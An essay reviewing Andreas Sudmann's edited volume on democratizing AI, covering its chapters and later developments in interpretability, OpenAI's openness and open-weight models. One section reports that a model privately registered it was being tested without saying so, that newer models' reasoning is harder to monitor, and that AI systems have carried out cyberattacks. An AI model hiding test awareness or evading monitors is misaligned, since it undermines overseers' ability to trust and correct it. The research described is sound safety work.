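# "The Democratization of Artificial Intelligence" (2019), edited by Andreas Sudmann

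## The book and its nineteen texts

*The Democratization of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is a collection of nineteen texts about the politics of artificial intelligence (AI). The German media scholar Andreas Sudmann edited it, and transcript, a press in Bielefeld, published it with the subtitle *Net Politics in the Era of Learning Algorithms*. By then, technology companies had begun to talk about "democratizing AI", meaning making it available to everyone. The contributors examine what that promise leaves out, and Sudmann argues that access to AI is not enough without control over it.

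At the time, Sudmann taught media studies at Ruhr University Bochum, where he worked on the aesthetics, politics and philosophy of digital media, particularly AI. He has since edited more books on the subject, including one on ChatGPT and other "Quatschmaschinen" (roughly, babble machines), which the Inlibra catalogue lists under his name alongside Anna Tuschling and Bernhard J. Dotzler. The three also edit the series "KI-Kritik / AI Critique", and the 2019 collection is its first volume.

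Sudmann notes in the acknowledgements that part of the book goes back to a 2018 conference in Bochum, held with money from the Center for Advanced Internet Studies. The electronic version is free because libraries paid for it through Knowledge Unlatched, an initiative for open-access books. Anyone may copy it for non-commercial purposes, but not change it. The copyright page and the open-access library OAPEN both date the book to 2019. Inlibra gives 2020 without explanation, but the ISBNs are identical, so both dates refer to the same edition.

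The editors draw on two philosophers to explain the word "critique" in the series title. For Immanuel Kant, it meant examining how something works by asking what makes it possible. Michel Foucault added a more rebellious sense, "the art of not being governed like that and at that cost".

### What the authors were reacting to

The contributors mostly use "AI" to mean machine learning, in which programs find statistical patterns in data and use them to predict an output for a new input, without a programmer writing the rule. Sudmann distinguishes machine learning from artificial neural networks, which are only one kind of it, though the kind behind the AI boom. A neural network consists of many simple, connected units that loosely imitate nerve cells, work in parallel and are arranged in layers. Early layers respond to simple patterns, such as an edge in a photograph, and later layers respond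 to more complex ones. Deep learning is machine learning that uses networks with several such layers. Networks are trained with a procedure called backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and slightly adjusts the connection's strength to make the next error smaller.

Researchers had worked on artificial neural networks since the 1940s, but for most of that time their colleagues thought the idea a dead end. That changed in 2012, when a team from the University of Toronto won ImageNet, an image-recognition competition, by a wide margin. It had trained its network on graphics processors, the fast parallel chips used in game consoles. The big technology firms began to buy start-ups. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and from then on, in Sudmann's account, AI was a topic in most fields of research,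 including the humanities. The book followed in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and this shows in some of its claims about the limits of machines.

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they cannot see or understand. Engineers can measure the activity of every unit in a neural network and still be unable to fully explain why it gave a particular answer. Methods that try to provide this explanation are called explainable AI. Sudmann points out that the importance of this opacity depends on the use, and that it matters less in a program that reads medieval handwriting than in one that rates a person's credit. Companies add to the opacity when they keep their code secret. Google publishes TensorFlow, its software library for machine learning, as open source, which means that anyone may read, use and change the code, but this does not make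 a trained network any easier to understand.

Sudmann uses the subtitle's "net politics" as an umbrella term for all the ways in which networks and politics affect each other. The networks may be social or cultural as well as technical, and they include telephone exchanges and stock markets as well as the internet. The term excludes very little, and the collection is correspondingly varied. It has no formal parts, but Sudmann's introduction discusses the chapters in a sensible order, from concepts to infrastructures, then forms of critique, and finally democratization itself.

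### Concepts and metaphors

The anthropologist Anne Dippel begins by watching her newborn son learn with his whole body and under constant care. She concludes that words like "learning" and "intelligence" fit machines badly and hide the (mostly female) work of raising people. Her second commentary draws on fieldwork at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, among physicists and computer scientists, one of whom dreams that humans will live forever by merging with AI. She would rather think of AI as an alien that plays Go without any notion of its own death. Near the end, she demands that AI belong to the people, since their data feeds it. She does not say how such ownership would work, and concedes that it is hard to imagine under the present political and economic system.

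V. N. Alexander draws on biology to attack the metaphor. Alan Turing, who asked in 1950 whether machines can think, spent his last years studying how chemicals that react and spread through tissue can form spots and stripes without outside direction. Alexander thinks that brains organize themselves in a similar way and that neural networks, which reinforce whatever occurs most often, do not. She therefore calls AI in the courts "stereotyping on steroids". A program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend can only treat him as one of a type, which she thinks undermines the individual freedom on which democracy rests. She wants strict privacy, open-source software and personal storage outside the big companies' clouds, so that nobody can collect the data for such predictions.

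Part of her evidence is out of date. She cites chatbots that miss jokes and translation programs that get puns wrong, but today's models are far better at both. Her point about types still holds, because a risk score describes people who resemble the defendant.

### Infrastructures and uses

Axel Volmar uses the word "democratization" more ironically than the book's other contributors. He writes that voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri democratize AI "by sheer mass exposure". The market analysts at Canalys expected more than 200 million smart speakers to be in use by the end of 2019. Volmar goes back to the telephone to explain what these devices are for.

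In 1963 the Bell telephone company in the United States introduced push-button phones. Each button produced a pair of tones meant for the switching equipment rather than for human ears. Because the tones travelled down the line as speech did, callers could also use them to operate any suitable machine on the network. Volmar calls them "productive sounds", meaning sounds that do work. The call center industry developed around these tones. From the 1970s, callers pressed buttons to choose from recorded menus, which took over the routine part of a call, while human agents handled the rest. Speech recognition later let callers talk instead of pressing buttons. At each step companies saved labor, partly by using machines and partly by getting customers to do the work, which came to include speaking in a way that a machine could recognize.

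Companies then became interested in the voice itself. Call centers had huge stores of recorded conversations, and software could search them for mood, hesitation or the caller's age, or predict whether a debtor was likely to pay. One vendor's brochure calls speech "an untapped goldmine". Volmar argues that home assistants bring this business into people's homes. They serve their users but also collect data on them, because the recordings go to the company's servers.

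His evidence for this last step is thinner than for the history. He documents voice analysis in call centers from the industry's own publications, and infers from this that perhaps a dozen hidden systems also listen in behind a smart speaker. He says openly that he studies the programs' purposes and marketing because he has no access to the programs themselves. The main point, that millions of people can have access to an AI system but no say in what its owner does with their voices, does not depend on the number of systems.

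Armin Beverungen writes about the algorithms that trade in financial markets, and distinguishes those of high-frequency traders from those of hedge funds. High-frequency traders compete on speed, in millionths or even billionths of a second, and have to keep their algorithms simple because elaborate calculations would take too long. Hedge funds hold their positions for hours, days or weeks, which leaves time for machine learning. By 2019 most large hedge funds claimed to use AI, and the data available to them had expanded from prices to news, satellite images and social media posts, including posts by people who have never bought a share.

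Beverungen finds several obstacles to public control of these algorithms. The fast trades are over before anyone could step in. The learning algorithms are hard to interpret, and the firms keep their strategies as trade secrets. Some trading platforms, known as dark pools, hide their lists of buy and sell orders. The algorithms also react to one another, so a regulator who understood each of them would still not know what they will do together. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, high-frequency algorithms reacted to each other's trades, and the Dow Jones share index had its largest fall within a single day up to then. Beverungen also cites Neil Johnson and colleagues, who counted more than 18,000 smaller "ultrafast extreme events" over five years.

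Two proposals for reform deal with speed. The trading platform IEX sends orders through a 61-kilometer coil of cable to take away the fast traders' advantage, and the economist Eric Budish and his coauthors propose replacing continuous trading with auctions, perhaps one every second. Neither makes a learning algorithm easier to understand, and Beverungen doubts that either would make finance more democratic. The crashes he discusses come from older and often quite simple algorithms, so we can learn little from them about AI in particular. But if regulators made only limited headway against simple programs, there is not much reason to expect more against complicated ones.

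The Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV) should be an easier case. It is a public body under a government ministry, manages about a third of the state budget and holds records on most of the population. Its staff called these records "our gold". Lisa Reutter and Hendrik Storstein Spilker spent three weeks in January 2018 with NAV's new data science team, interviewed eleven people in and around it and read internal documents. One of the agency's plans was a tool to sort newly unemployed people into those who need close support and those who will probably find work with little help, a judgment human advisers had made until then.

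Reutter and Spilker found a team that had hardly begun on its algorithms because it was so busy looking for data. One informant estimated that 95 percent of the agency's data lay outside its tidy statistical warehouse, in raw databases, and the team wanted this raw data. Earlier reorganizations had scattered it across units that often did not know they were responsible for it. The team could not yet combine municipal records with those of the central government. It also could not always interpret the data it obtained. In a plot of a simple employment register, a blank space could mean that a person had no work, that an employer had forgotten to file a form, or that someone had made a typing error. The data scientists had to ask a colleague from user support how people actually filled in the register.

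The last obstacle was the lack of clear legal rules for reusing welfare records in machine learning. The agency preferred to leave data unused rather than risk citizens' trust. It could not use neural networks because, the two authors report, the public service did not allow methods whose decisions nobody can explain.

The study covers one team at an early stage, based on a short visit of three weeks. But it found that insiders at NAV were unsure themselves, which corrects a common assumption in writing about black boxes that the experts inside know everything while the public knows nothing. Citizens would have learned rather little from the published code, because much depended on earlier choices about which records to use and how to interpret blank entries. Reutter and Spilker want a wider range of people involved in such choices, beginning with social scientists.

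### Forms of critique

Tobias Matzner asks where criticism of AI should get its standard from. He thinks it is too simple to say that biased data spoil a neutral technology. He also disagrees with the philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, who sees government by algorithm as a threat to human spontaneity as such, and with the media theorist Wendy Chun, who wants people to "warily embrace" their new entanglements even though some of these hurt. Matzner wants to examine how AI affects people in different positions. When a face-recognition gate at a border fails to recognize an EU citizen, the citizen sees a malfunction, while a migrant may see a threatening decision. A democratic approach would first find out how a system affects people unlike oneself, then look for a design that also works from their positions. Matzner leaves open who should organize this.

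Stefan Rieger treats participation as a matter of making technology simpler. His examples include LumiTouch, a pair of picture frames linked over the internet. When someone touches one, the other lights up, so a sick or elderly person can keep in contact without typing or speaking. Researchers now take the same approach when designing for small children, cats and dogs. This is a generous idea of who may take part, but it mainly concerns access and does not settle who decides what happens to the data.

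The philosopher Yvonne Förster worries that people stop thinking about technology when it works too well. Martin Heidegger observed that a skilled carpenter stops noticing the hammer, and designers want AI to go unnoticed in the same way. Förster concludes that some friction is necessary, because people start to think about a device when it fails. Homes and cities full of sensors make such reflection harder, since they predict what people will do and respond before anyone asks.

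Two other chapters deal more directly with institutions and power. Jonathan Roberge, Kevin Morin and Marius Senneville write about the AI industry in Montréal, and Dan McQuillan writes about AI as a tool of austerity.

### Democratizing AI

Most of the remaining chapters discuss democratization by name. Alexander Monea writes on race in computer vision, Marcus Burkhardt on the code-sharing platform GitHub, Frank Pasquale on the size of corporations, and Christian Djeffal on law. Sudmann's second text is about the company OpenAI.

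Ina Schieferdecker, Jürgen Großmann and Martin A. Schneider ask, from an engineering perspective, how to check AI systems in cars, banks or hospitals before and during use. They consider testing the best-known and most effective method. In Sudmann's summary, they also suggest that tests could become a digital commons, a shared stock for comparing systems. The proposal is modest but has a practical advantage, since testers can try out a system even when they can't see how it works inside.

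Jens Schröter writes about art. The auction house Christie's had sold a picture that a group of artists made with an AI system, and the group announced that it wanted to democratize AI through art. Schröter recalls that the "information aesthetics" of the 1960s already raised similar questions about creative machines, and argues that setting "man" against "machine" in the abstract cannot answer them.

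The book closes with Sudmann's interview with the computer scientist Alexander Waibel on neural networks and the processing of human language, whose title includes the phrase "Orwellian future at our doorstep". In his introduction, Sudmann explains that this field is political partly because the military has funded a large part of the work on machine translation, in the United States chiefly through the research agency DARPA. During the Cold War, each side wanted to read what the other was writing.

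## Access or control: Sudmann's argument and the case of OpenAI

The companies' offer was better than their critics sometimes admit. Microsoft wanted to put AI into the hands of "every person and every organization", and by 2019 the large firms were simplifying and automating their tools so that people without training in machine learning could use them. They also gave away software libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, and opened their data centers to outsiders through cloud services, so a small laboratory no longer had to buy its own machines.

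Sudmann mentions a smartphone app that detects plant diseases in Africa. Its developers built it with TensorFlow, and it works without an internet connection. Farmers benefit because they can find out in the field what is wrong with a crop. TensorFlow's open-source license also lets the developers change the code and keep their version even if Google stops maintaining the library, so access can bring some control with it. This is probably the best argument for the companies' view, and Sudmann gives it little space.

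### What access leaves out

Sudmann replies that calling for the democratization of AI implies that AI is not democratic yet, or at least tends not to be. He thinks there are good reasons to believe this, because companies and governments develop AI to replace or surpass people, to make economies grow and to gain geopolitical power, and these aims have little to do with equality. By democratization he means a political culture in which people are well informed, take part and criticize authority. The companies' version of democratization reminds him of the 1990s, when enthusiasts expected the internet to free people almost automatically.

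He then looks at what the firms get in return. Google expected researchers who used its resources for free to publish their results, and perhaps their code. Outside developers improve free tools at little cost to the owner. Openness also earns a company respect among researchers and helps it hire them. The exchange can benefit both sides, but these returns explain why a company might share its tools without intending to share its power.

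Citing Vincenzo Lomonaco and Marta Ziosi, Sudmann argues that democratizing a technology means providing access to its use and "also the possibility of its control". Someone who rents AI from a cloud service may have excellent access but no say when the company changes the price, the rules or the model. A company that wants to democratize AI must therefore be willing, at least in principle, to limit its own sovereignty or let outsiders intervene.

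Sudmann adds that the firms' enthusiasm for "democratic AI" shows how little the idea threatens them. This inference is weak, because companies also embrace ideas when they are under pressure and hope to influence what comes next. Sudmann himself recalls that Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, after two scandals, told Congress he was willing in principle to support data-protection rules. And if the firms had rejected the idea, a critic could have taken that as proof that they feared democracy. Sudmann can conclude only that the companies embraced access, and that access alone cost them little. A better test would be what a company does once openness becomes expensive.

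Sudmann leaves open how control would work. He mentions state supervision as one possibility and suspects that there is no general answer. That is honest, but the gap matters because control is not always democratic. An authoritarian government that dictates what a chatbot may tell its users also controls AI. Much depends on who exercises control and who can remove them, and he leaves the legal side of this to Christian Djeffal's chapter.

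### Opening the black box

People who want to control a system need some idea of what it is doing. Sudmann's chapter on OpenAI, first published in a journal in 2018, therefore discusses the black box problem before turning to the company. He calls his approach "infra-medial", meaning he looks beneath the apps and screens at the people, data and code that shape an AI system. He borrows the sociologist Bruno Latour's idea that such go-betweens change whatever passes through them. For example, networks began to recognize actions and gestures when researchers trained them on short video clips instead of photographs.

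His example of prejudice works less well. In 2016 Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and sexist statements. Sudmann uses the case to argue that bias comes largely from the people who design and label training data, including crowd-workers hired through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. But the Twitter users were not labeling anything. The case does support his broader point that anyone who examines only the algorithm overlooks the people whose input trained it.

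Sudmann considers the opacity of neural networks real but exaggerated. He cites Deep Patient, a program from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai that predicted diseases, even schizophrenia, surprisingly well, though its developers could not explain to doctors how it did so. But the mathematics is advanced but fairly straightforward statistics, and the engineer Roland Memisevic points out that a network is much easier to inspect than a brain. Engineers can discover, for instance, that certain ear shapes make a network mistake a dog for a cat, though they have far more trouble following the combined effect of a great many units.

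Explainable AI is one possible way to close this gap. LIME, a program by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin, tests how a network responds to different inputs without examining its internal workings. Suppose a network has rated a film review as positive. LIME makes thousands of variants of the review with words missing or replaced, runs them through the network and records how the rating changes. It then fits a simple formula that gives each word a weight. If the rating drops whenever "Daniel Day Lewis" is missing, the actor's name gets a large weight. The formula is valid only for texts similar to this review, and it does not describe the steps the network took to reach its rating.

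DeepDream, which Google engineers introduced in 2015, alters an image little by little so that a neural network detects, say, a dog in it more and more strongly. The strengths of the network's connections stay fixed, whereas in training they change and the images stay the same. After enough rounds, a photograph of a pizza is full of small dog faces. People can see from this which shapes the network associates with dogs and how differently from a human being it treats a picture, but not why it made a particular decision.

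Researchers in Berkeley and at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics built a model that justifies its answers in words. They trained it on one dataset about what pictures show and another that supplies reasons. When someone asks whether the person in a photograph is flying, it can answer no, because the feet are still on the ground, and highlight the evidence in the image. However, because it learned from examples what a good reason sounds like, it can produce a sensible justification that has little to do with its own calculations.

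Sudmann denies that any of these methods really explains a network. He argues that they offer correlations, while laws and regulations require causes, and that a machine that explained its own workings might need a kind of self-consciousness. He asks for too much. LIME does test a cause, though a shallow one, by changing the input and checking whether the output changes. If a bank's program refuses a loan but grants it when the applicant's address is changed, the applicant has learned something a court could use, even though nobody has understood the network. A machine also doesn't need to be self-conscious for people to study it from outside.

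### What researchers can see now

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that neural networks were inscrutable. Interpretability researchers set out to disprove this by studying the networks' internal mechanisms, and Anthropic's team long hoped to understand these completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved toward work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Smith and colleagues, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025. Sudmann noted in 2018 that there was no full explanation of how neural networks work. There still isn't one, and two leading teams no longer make finding it their main goal.

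They do have partial translations, some of them impressive. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The pair scores better when the rebuilt numbers are closer to the original. Unlike the Berkeley model, this pair does not learn from a collection of ready-made reasons.

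Anthropic used the method to check its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The descriptions showed that the model sometimes registered that it was being tested without mentioning this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed such findings with independent methods. This was necessary because the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, and a description that helps to rebuild the numbers could still mislead a reader.

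Other tools work on a smaller scale. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. The basic method estimates how small changes at a layer would affect what comes later, and averages these estimates over many places in a text. Their version sorts the activations into groups and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In preliminary tests, it was better than the basic method at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single units usually detect harmful text less well than purpose-trained classifiers but can help an auditor find hidden behavior.

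This work has become more urgent because a simpler method, reading the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, is getting worse. Newer models can do more of the work without writing it down. Lindsey gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and cites an OpenAI report that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic already runs monitors that read a model's internal activity, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

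Researchers can now often tell what information a network is using, and sometimes catch behavior that is not visible in its output. They cannot fully explain an answer or guarantee that they have missed nothing. The tools also raise a political problem because they require access to the model's internals. Shone and Dunlap could work on models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the numbers a model learned in training. With a closed model, outsiders can look inside only if the company lets them. Better interpretability therefore gives owners more control first, and others' control depends on what the owners disclose.

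### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI had seemed likely to disclose a lot. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company that would create value "for everyone rather than shareholders". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world.

Sudmann gets two details of OpenAI's founding wrong. He dates it to October 2015, but OpenAI announced it on December 11. He also writes that the founders, among them Elon Musk and Sam Altman, "invested more than US$1 billion". According to OpenAI, the funders were donating and had committed $1 billion in total, of which it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. In *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, *Fortune*'s reporter Higginbotham (2015) also wrote that companies would "invest"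 the money, while another press report, *Tech titans pledge $1 bn for artificial intelligence research* (2015), more accurately used "pledge". OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations.

This difference affects the argument because Sudmann cites the large amount of invested capital as a reason to distrust OpenAI's ideals, and donors, unlike investors, do not expect a return. His suspicion fits the company better from March 2019, when it created a "capped-profit" arm that could take investment but limited investors' returns. He mentions this change in a footnote.

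Sudmann's main finding holds up better. He looked for OpenAI's program of democratization and found that the organization published at conferences, released software tools and wrote blog posts, as Facebook and Microsoft did. Its research resembled DeepMind's in emphasizing programs that learn by trial and error in games and other simulations. He concluded that OpenAI cared more about the race to build a general AI than about any concrete political vision.

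Sudmann could have gone further. He calls democratizing AI OpenAI's "central claim", yet the company did not use the word in its announcement or in any of the passages he quotes. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and a leading institution to put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. In Sudmann's terms, OpenAI promised access but asked people to trust it with control, since it offered the public no vote, no seat on the board and no right to object.

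### Bostrom's button and the end of openness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the dangers of advanced AI widely known, doubted that openness was safe. He told *Wired* in 2016 that nobody should give everyone a button that can do bad things to the world. In a more careful 2017 paper on the subject, he argues that openness about safety measures or goals can be good, but that openness about source code is not necessarily good.

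In his chapter, Sudmann answers the remark about the button by pointing to nuclear weapons, which he says show how difficult it is to keep a dangerous button to oneself. Secrecy can also fail for technical reasons. In 2016, researchers showed that they could copy some machine learning models almost perfectly just by sending them queries. These are fair objections to relying on secrecy, but they don't show that publication is safe, and Sudmann admits that he doesn't know how to prevent the misuse of an open AI.

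More recent evidence favors Bostrom. Lindsey reports that AI systems, including Claude, have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, so the button is less hypothetical than it was in 2018. Nobody can recall a model's weights once thousands of people have downloaded them, and developers may not be able to remove dangerous knowledge before release. When Shone and Dunlap tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous material about cybersecurity, most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than delete it.

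OpenAI's founders may have had such limits in mind from the start. Conn (2015) reproduced the press release in *OpenAI Announced*, on the website of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies. In that copy, AI should be distributed as widely "as is possible safely". The word "safely" is missing from OpenAI's page and from Sudmann's quotation.

Sudmann was sure, however, that OpenAI could not keep all relevant knowledge secret, because doing so would destroy the company's identity. OpenAI never kept everything secret, but it kept enough secret to prove him wrong about its identity. In January 2016, weeks after the company was announced, its research director Ilya Sutskever wrote to the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant that everyone should benefit. Sudmann could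 not have known this, since OpenAI published the email only in 2024, during its quarrel with Musk. But the company had already written in its public charter of April 2018 that it expected to publish less for safety reasons.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue almost any text, but held back the full version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the complete model that November, after finding no strong evidence of harm. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it did not release the model itself. In its technical report it withheld the model's size, the computing power and data used to train it, and the training method, citing both competition and safety. By then people all over the world were using ChatGPT, so far more people had access to OpenAI's systems than in 2019, though the company disclosed less about how it built them.

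OpenAI partly reversed course in August 2025, when it released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2. Anyone could run and adapt them, but OpenAI did not publish their training data, and it kept its most capable models closed. Its position is roughly the same in late 2026. It withholds the weights of its leading models but publishes some findings about their risks, such as the report on GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. This is close to what Bostrom recommended, although commercial interest would have led the company to adopt much the same policy.

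The restructuring of October 2025 is more relevant to the question of control. OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The original non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint the board, while Microsoft held about 27 percent. OpenAI had earlier planned to end the non-profit's control, but it gave up this plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who then attached conditions to the deal. These outsiders could limit what the company did because it had begun as a charity, and the public has no comparable hold over its competitors.

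### Data

Sudmann thinks publishing code would not be enough, even if companies did it consistently. AI systems learn from data, and people have little control over who collects theirs. Even careful people are exposed. Until about 2015, for example, a Facebook user who agreed to an app's terms could give it access to friends' personal information. Sudmann concludes that AI cannot become democratic without democratic standards for data in general.

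He does not say what these standards should contain. In this chapter he can hardly think of a law that protects people from the misuse of data, although in his introduction he cites the European Union's data protection regulation as one that already sets requirements. But the Facebook example shows why individual consent cannot solve the problem, since one person's consent can expose another.

OpenAI's later releases support his emphasis on data. The company withheld GPT-4's training data and nearly everything else about the model. In 2025 it released the weights of two models but again withheld their training data. Sudmann also cites the sociologist Jenna Burrell, who distinguishes the opacity of the algorithms themselves from corporate secrecy. Since 2018 researchers have made the algorithms a little less opaque, while OpenAI has become much more secretive.

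## Who holds power over AI, and how it might be shared

If open tools spread power over AI, the effect should be visible where people share them. Marcus Burkhardt looked for it on GitHub, the main platform for publishing code, which Microsoft has owned since 2018. Each project has a "repository", a folder of files that other users can bookmark ("star") or copy ("fork"), usually to propose a change or start their own version.

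GitHub's search interface returns at most 1,000 results per query. Burkhardt therefore ran about fifty search terms and split any search that hit the limit, first by programming language, then by forks, stars and size. Some of these narrower searches still exceeded the limit, mainly those for tiny Python projects that nobody had forked or starred, and he could not search private repositories. Since the public projects he is known to have missed are mostly obscure, attention is probably even more concentrated than his figures show.

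Burkhardt found 211,802 repositories on GitHub. Only 1,751 of them, or 0.83 percent, had at least 100 forks (he writes "less than 0.8 percent", which is slightly too low), and 3,951, or 1.87 percent, had at least 100 stars. Much of the rest was coursework, experiments and abandoned projects. By his count, 115 of the 200 most popular repositories offered teaching material or other information, and 42 were libraries and frameworks, the ready-made code that programmers use to build AI systems. Only one was a dataset, though GitHub is not well suited to hosting large datasets.

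The many free tutorials make AI more accessible, but companies also use some of them to recruit customers. Amazon's collection of examples, for instance, teaches people to use Amazon's own cloud platform. Burkhardt concludes that open source has become a field of corporate competition, citing Google's TensorFlow, Facebook's PyTorch and Microsoft's CNTK. He does not say how many of the 42 libraries belonged to companies. That would have been a better test than forks and stars, because a few projects attract most of the attention on almost any platform, whoever owns them.

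The libraries' later history supports him. A university institute in Montréal developed Theano and announced in 2017 that it would stop, partly because "strong industrial players" were backing rivals. Microsoft stopped adding features to CNTK in 2019. TensorFlow survives, but most researchers moved to PyTorch, and Google's own researchers increasingly use JAX, another Google library. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, handed PyTorch to a foundation whose first board also included AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Meta gave up sole control, which most companies don't do, but it shared that control with other large companies.

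### How far open models trail

Attention has since moved from libraries to trained models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

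Other measures produce somewhat different estimates. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare for tests they have seen. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that only one closed model scored higher than Kimi on another index in October. Raschka adds that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

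Openly published models lag only a few months behind the best on sale, so anyone with enough computing power can run and adapt a model nearly as good, and no company can take it away or raise its price. In that respect, openness has given people more control than Sudmann expected. But each user controls only a copy, and the public has no say in what Moonshot or Amazon trains next or whether they publish it.

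### Open science in Montréal

Jonathan Roberge, Kevin Morin and Marius Senneville studied this kind of openness in Montréal's AI industry. Between 2016 and 2018 they interviewed twelve machine learning specialists and four science journalists, and read more than 400 newspaper and magazine articles. They argue that the most opaque part of AI may be its political economy, meaning who pays for it, who decides and who profits.

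Québec's government gave its new AI cluster an initial budget of 100 million Canadian dollars. About 80 percent went to MILA, the institute that developed Theano and was led by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. A businessman who helped run the cluster became head of MILA's board some months later. Bengio had also co-founded Element AI, a start-up that sold AI to banks and insurers and drew on a network of more than twenty academics. Other professors worked for Google, DeepMind or Facebook while holding university posts. MILA also moved into the building where Element AI had its offices.

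The companies encouraged their researchers to publish, and people called this open science. One scientist told the three authors, "It's just fake." He explained that companies shared their algorithms but kept the data, and that he could do nothing with the algorithms without it. A computer scientist who worked in healthcare compared funding deep learning to betting millions on a single number at roulette.

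These quotations are good, but the authors say that only two or three of their interviewees were critical. The money and the double posts are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. The double posts also had a benefit, since they kept people teaching who might otherwise have left the university. The authors worry that value created with public money is moving into private hands and that nobody has set clear limits. The American software company ServiceNow bought Element AI in 2020, which suggests they were right.

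### Google's answer to a racist label

In June 2015 the new Google Photos app labeled pictures of the software engineer Jacky Alcine and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologized and promised to get better at recognizing dark-skinned faces. Alexander Monea examines what the company did instead.

More than two years later, *Wired* magazine ran 40,000 pictures, many of them of animals, through the app. Searches for "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" found nothing, because Google had removed those words. When *Wired* uploaded more than 10,000 photographs used in face-recognition research and searched for "black man" and "black woman", the app returned black-and-white photographs of men and women, regardless of race. In 2023 *The New York Times* found that the app still could not find a gorilla.

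Monea thinks a system can either make race highly visible, as a stereotype, or make it invisible, and that both options are bad. Making race invisible ends the insult but can hide a continuing failure. He cites researchers who found that systems for detecting pedestrians were less reliable with darker-skinned people, and whose training data showed almost 3.5 times as many light-skinned people. They could discover this only because someone had labeled the pictures by skin tone. But testers need such labels much more than users do, and there are good reasons not to let a photo app sort a user's friends by race. Monea's case would be stronger if he separated the needs of testers from those of users.

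Monea's suggestion that Google's network made the original error because it absorbed bias from ImageNet, the collection of pictures behind the 2012 competition, is doubtful. He examined ImageNet's category for Black people and found that 79 of the 1,286 images still online showed people in blackface, nearly all of them dressed as Zwarte Piet, the companion of the Dutch Saint Nicholas. But the competition for which Google built the network used only 1,000 of ImageNet's categories, and the category for Black people was not one of them. Google does not let outsiders examine the system, so Monea had to rely on a method he calls "speculative". One of the remedies he supports is to give trusted outside auditors access.

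### Breaking up the giants or regulating them

Audits would show what a company does without changing how much power it has. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning must fail because knowledge of what people want, and what they would pay, is scattered among millions of them. The law professor Frank Pasquale thinks that giant companies now come close to collecting that knowledge, and his concern is the power they hold. Amazon can watch which of its independent sellers' products do well and then sell its own. It also settles disputes between sellers and buyers, as a court might. Pasquale calls this "functional sovereignty" because a company that supervises a market is doing part of a government's job.

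He divides the critics into two camps, named after two founders of the United States. Jeffersonians want power in many hands and would break up the largest companies. Hamiltonians think that size can be useful, or at least inevitable, and want a state strong enough to regulate these companies as it regulates electricity suppliers. The camps can disagree about Facebook's decision to restrict other firms' access to its users' data. Jeffersonians see a monopolist withholding data that future rivals would need, while Hamiltonians could approve because nobody can reliably control data once it has spread.

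Pasquale favors the Jeffersonians when a company wants to grow without a productive reason. He accepts growth that improves a product or service. A fleet of self-driving cars, for example, may need a great deal of traffic data in one place, and Amazon might buy a manufacturer to build a better e-reader. But he thinks the authorities should stop a merger whose main purpose is to gain bargaining power over suppliers or customers. By this test, he writes, they should have blocked Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick and Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

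For dominant companies that nobody can break up, he turns to Hamiltonian tools. A regulator could monitor how Google treats competitors in its search results. The state could cap a platform's share of each transaction, as American health insurers may keep only 15 to 20 percent of premiums.

This test is hard to apply to AI. Models improve with more data and computing power, so two AI companies could give a strong productive reason to merge and still end up with the power over people that Pasquale fears.

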